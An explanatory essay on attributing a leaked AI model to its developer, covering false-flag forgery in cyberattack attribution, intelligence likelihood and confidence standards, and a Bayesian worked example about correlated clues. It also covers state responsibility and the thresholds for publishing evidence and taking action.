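Kaspersky researcher Vitaly Kamluk was certain that the attackers had planted the header but said he didn't know who they were. Kaspersky's *The Olympic False Flag* did not identify them either, but noted that they had used a privacy service and a hosting company previously associated with Sofacy, a Russian-speaking group. In October 2020, American prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers over several attacks, including this one.

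A perfect match with only one group is strong evidence against coincidence, but it doesn't rule out forgery. Suppose Lazarus programs always have this header, and the chance of an accidental match is one in a million. If 1 per cent of other attackers would copy the header, a program from Lazarus is only about 100 times as likely to match as one from another attacker. Making accidental matches even rarer would hardly change that figure.

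The researchers exposed the forgery by comparing a label with what it described. Analysts can similarly compare a model's actual loss with the loss recorded in its training log. These checks can catch a forger who copies one feature perfectly but fails to make the others consistent with it.

### Likelihood and confidence

American intelligence analysts must follow Intelligence Community Directive 203, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Analytic Standards* (2015). It gives seven terms for likelihood: almost no chance (1–5 per cent), very unlikely (5–20), unlikely (20–45), roughly even chance (45–55), likely (55–80), very likely (80–95) and almost certain (95–99). Analysts may use a second set of terms, such as "remote" and "highly probable", but the directive discourages mixing the two.

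Confidence is separate from likelihood and describes how well supported a judgement is. After 10,000 throws of a coin, an analyst may be highly confident that it has a 50 per cent chance of landing heads. Another analyst may give a 50 per cent chance that a company trained a leaked model only because there is little evidence either way. Both would write "roughly even chance", but the second should have low confidence. To prevent confusion, the directive forbids putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence.

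The directive doesn't define high, moderate or low confidence, and according to a paper from the National Intelligence University, agencies have used the terms inconsistently. Private companies have written their own definitions. In Sophos' *Explanation of Confidence and Estimative Language*, high confidence generally requires sound reasoning, consistent, high-quality reporting from multiple sources, and few gaps or assumptions. A report on a leaked model should therefore define the confidence terms it uses.

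Analysts must also distinguish their evidence from their assumptions, assess plausible alternatives and, where appropriate, describe what would change their judgement. When they attribute a model, the alternatives should always include a developer nobody has thought of.

### A worked example

All the names and numbers in this example are invented. Police find an unlabelled chat model on a seized server and suspect three companies: Alder, Birch and Cedar. Alder has published a base model that anyone can download. Before examining the files, the analyst gives each company a 20 per cent chance of being the developer and leaves 40 per cent for someone else.

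The tokenizer turns out to match Alder's. The weights descend from Alder's open base model, the effective cutoff is close to that model's, and the refusals use the same stock statements. The analyst estimates how often a model from each possible developer would show each clue:

| Clue | Alder | Birch | Cedar | Someone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokenizer | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Weights | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
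| Cutoff | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Refusals | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The likelihood ratios favoring Alder over someone else are 3 for the tokenizer, 4 for the weights, 2.3 for the cutoff and 3.5 for the refusals. Their product is 98. Before the clues, someone else was twice as likely as Alder. If the analyst multiplies the ratios, Alder becomes 49 times as likely as someone else.

To compare all four possibilities, the analyst multiplies each prior by the numbers in its column:

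- Alder: 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.07056
- Birch: 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.00072
- Cedar: 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.00008
- Someone else: 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.00144

These add up to 0.0728, of which Alder's share is 97 per cent. In the directive's terms, it is almost certain that Alder trained the model.

### Clues with a common cause

That conclusion is wrong, although every clue is genuine and every estimate in the table is reasonable. Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the clues are independent for any given developer. Here, a single decision to start from Alder's base model could have produced all of them. A company that fine-tunes that model starts with Alder's weights, usually keeps the tokenizer, and may inherit the cutoff and refusals.

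The correct way to add a clue is to ask how probable it is given the clues already counted. For two clues A and B and a developer D, the rule is

P(A and B | D) = P(A | D) × P(B | A and D)

Suppose the analyst counts the weights first. Once it is clear that the model descends from Alder's, the other three clues are about equally probable whoever did the fine-tuning. Their likelihood ratios are therefore about 1, and only the weights count. Multiplying the priors by the numbers for the weights gives 0.16 for Alder, 0.04 for Birch, 0.02 for Cedar and 0.08 for someone else, and dividing by their total of 0.30 gives the third row below:

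| Probability of each developer (%) | Alder | Birch | Cedar | Someone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the evidence | 20 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Four clues treated as independent | 97 | 1 | 0.1 | 2 |
| Common base model taken into account | 53 | 13 | 7 | 27 |
| Birch's unpublished manual added | 11 | 82 | 1 | 5 |

Alder has gone from near certainty to a roughly even chance, and even the 53 per cent depends heavily on the prior. If the analyst had started with 10 per cent for each company and 70 per cent for someone else, the result would be 32 per cent for Alder and 56 per cent for someone else.

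Cyber-attack analysts also know that related clues can be mistaken for independent evidence. The Cipher Brief gives the example of an attack during Moscow business hours, from a Russian internet address, by someone with a Cyrillic keyboard. Any hacker living in Russia might produce all three clues, with or without the government's support, and outsiders could imitate them. Counting them as three separate pieces of evidence for the government's involvement would greatly exaggerate the case.

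The analyst needs a clue from the later training. Suppose the model can recite parts of a product manual that Birch has never published. The analyst estimates that 30 per cent of models Birch fine-tuned from Alder's could do this, but only 1 per cent of those fine-tuned by anyone else. This raises Birch's probability from 13 to 82 per cent, as the last row shows, so this one clue outweighs everything the analyst learned from the base model.

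The manual could also be a false flag. If someone else would have included it 5 per cent of the time, perhaps to frame Birch, Birch's probability falls to 67 per cent. The manual's value as evidence also depends on nobody else having had a copy, as was true of the bamboo slips that exposed Llama3-V.

These probabilities are less precise than they look. The numbers for "someone else" are especially doubtful because they average over developers the analyst can't name. The calculation is still useful because the analyst has to state the assumptions, and others can change them to see which ones matter. A suitable report would say that Birch is very likely the developer and, in a separate sentence, that confidence is low because the key estimates are guesses.

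### From an organization to a state

Suppose the analyst still thinks there is an 82 per cent chance that Birch trained the model, and a 60 per cent chance that its government directed the work if it did. The probability that the government directed Birch to train the model is then 0.82 × 0.60, or 49 per cent. Birch is very likely the developer, but there is only a roughly even chance that its government directed the work.

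Under international law, a state is responsible for the acts of its own organs, such as a ministry or an army laboratory. It can also be responsible for what a private group does on its instructions or under its direction or control. Owning a company or paying for its research isn't normally enough. In 1986, the International Court of Justice found that the United States had financed, trained and armed the contras, a rebel force in Nicaragua. But the court did not hold it responsible for all the contras' violations of the laws of war, because there wasn't enough evidence that it had controlled the operations in which they occurred.

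An investigator who discovers that a ministry owns 60 per cent of Birch, or gave it a research grant, therefore has only a lead. An order to train the model, or a contract that specified its forbidden abilities, would be much better evidence. Investigators can't get this from the weights, because Birch could have trained exactly the same model for a ministry or for its own profit. They would have to find it in documents, messages or witness statements.

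They also have to avoid filling the gap in the evidence with what they already believe. Rid and Buchanan imagine Saudi investigators who trace an attack on the state oil company to a few Shia activists living in Saudi Arabia, and then assume that Iran gave the orders. An American analyst who traces a model to a Chinese company could make the same mistake by assuming that Beijing gave the orders.

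Governments could make this step easier when they write an agreement. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes states responsible for their national activities in space even when private organizations conduct them. Two states that agreed to ban certain models could accept the same responsibility for all developers in their territory. An accuser would then have to show who trained the model and where, but not who ordered it.

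### Whether to publish the evidence

A government that accuses another of a cyberattack has to decide how much evidence to release. Eichensehr (2020), in *The Law and Politics of Cyberattack Attribution*, describes international law's rules on the evidence for such accusations as notoriously underdeveloped. The United States, Britain, France and the Netherlands have treated public attribution as a political decision and resisted legal standards for it. Eichensehr agrees that a state may stay silent, but argues that a state that accuses another should have to provide enough evidence for others to cross-check the claim.

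The US government has varied widely in how much evidence it gives when attributing cyber-attacks. In an October 2012 speech, Defense Secretary Leon Panetta described an attack on the Saudi state oil company and, a few paragraphs later, mentioned Iran's efforts in cyberspace. The press took this as an accusation, though he had presented no evidence linking the two. In October 2016, two agencies formally blamed Russia for the theft and publication of Democratic Party material, but Banks's *State Responsibility and Attribution of Cyber Intrusions After Tallinn 2.0* (2017) points out that their statement contained no evidence either. The 2014 indictment of five Chinese officers gave far more detail about victims, methods and times, though Rid and Buchanan found less forensic detail in it than in a report on the same military unit by Mandiant, a private company.

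Rid and Buchanan give three reasons to publish more: it makes the accusation more credible, it lets outsiders improve the analysis, and it helps potential victims defend themselves. After Stuxnet was discovered, several companies and institutes studied different parts of the code and together learned far more than any of them had alone. The main argument against publishing is that it can expose an agency's sources and methods. An agency that releases an intercepted message may never intercept another from the same person.

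This conflict is less severe for technical evidence about models. If the leaked weights and the suspected base model are both public, the accuser can publish the comparison code, and anyone can repeat the comparison without access to secret information. But releasing a dangerous model would spread it, and releasing test prompts would help forgers. In those cases, the accuser could publish only the findings of independent laboratories, though that would convince fewer sceptics.

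Evidence about who ordered the training is the hardest to publish, because it is likely to come from spies or intercepts. Eichensehr's standard would therefore be hardest to meet for claims about who ordered the training, which matter most to a government, and easiest for claims about lineage. The accused state might also reject public attribution altogether, since the United States and China disagree about the practice, according to a joint study published by the Carnegie Endowment.

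### How much certainty is enough

A newspaper can publish a suspicion if it makes clear that it is only a suspicion and says who holds it. It can also correct a mistake quickly, as news outlets did when Xiaomi claimed Hunter Alpha as its own, though some readers will remember only the first story.

A court must decide on the evidence that the parties present, and each side can challenge the other's. But a criminal charge is not a court's finding. An American indictment requires only probable cause, a much lower standard than conviction, and defendants who stay abroad may never stand trial. Keitner's *Attribution by Indictment* counts more than a dozen American indictments since 2014 that implicated China, Iran, Russia or North Korea in malicious cyber activity, ten of them in 2018. Courts can also face questions of attribution in disputes between private companies. After the NotPetya attack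 of 2017, which the United States and its allies attributed to the Russian military, insurers refused to pay some victims because their policies excluded acts of war.

A government can act on secret evidence and choose its own threshold, which should depend on what it intends to do. Suppose acting against an innocent state would do harm *F*, and failing to act against a guilty one would do harm *M*. If *p* is the probability of guilt, acting does less expected harm when

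*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If wrongly imposed sanctions would do nine times as much harm as letting a guilty state go unpunished, the government should be at least 90 per cent sure of a state's guilt before imposing them. A request for an inspection might do only a quarter as much harm to an innocent state as a missed violation would do to everyone else, so 20 per cent would be enough. At the 49 per cent in the example, the government should ask for an inspection but not impose sanctions.
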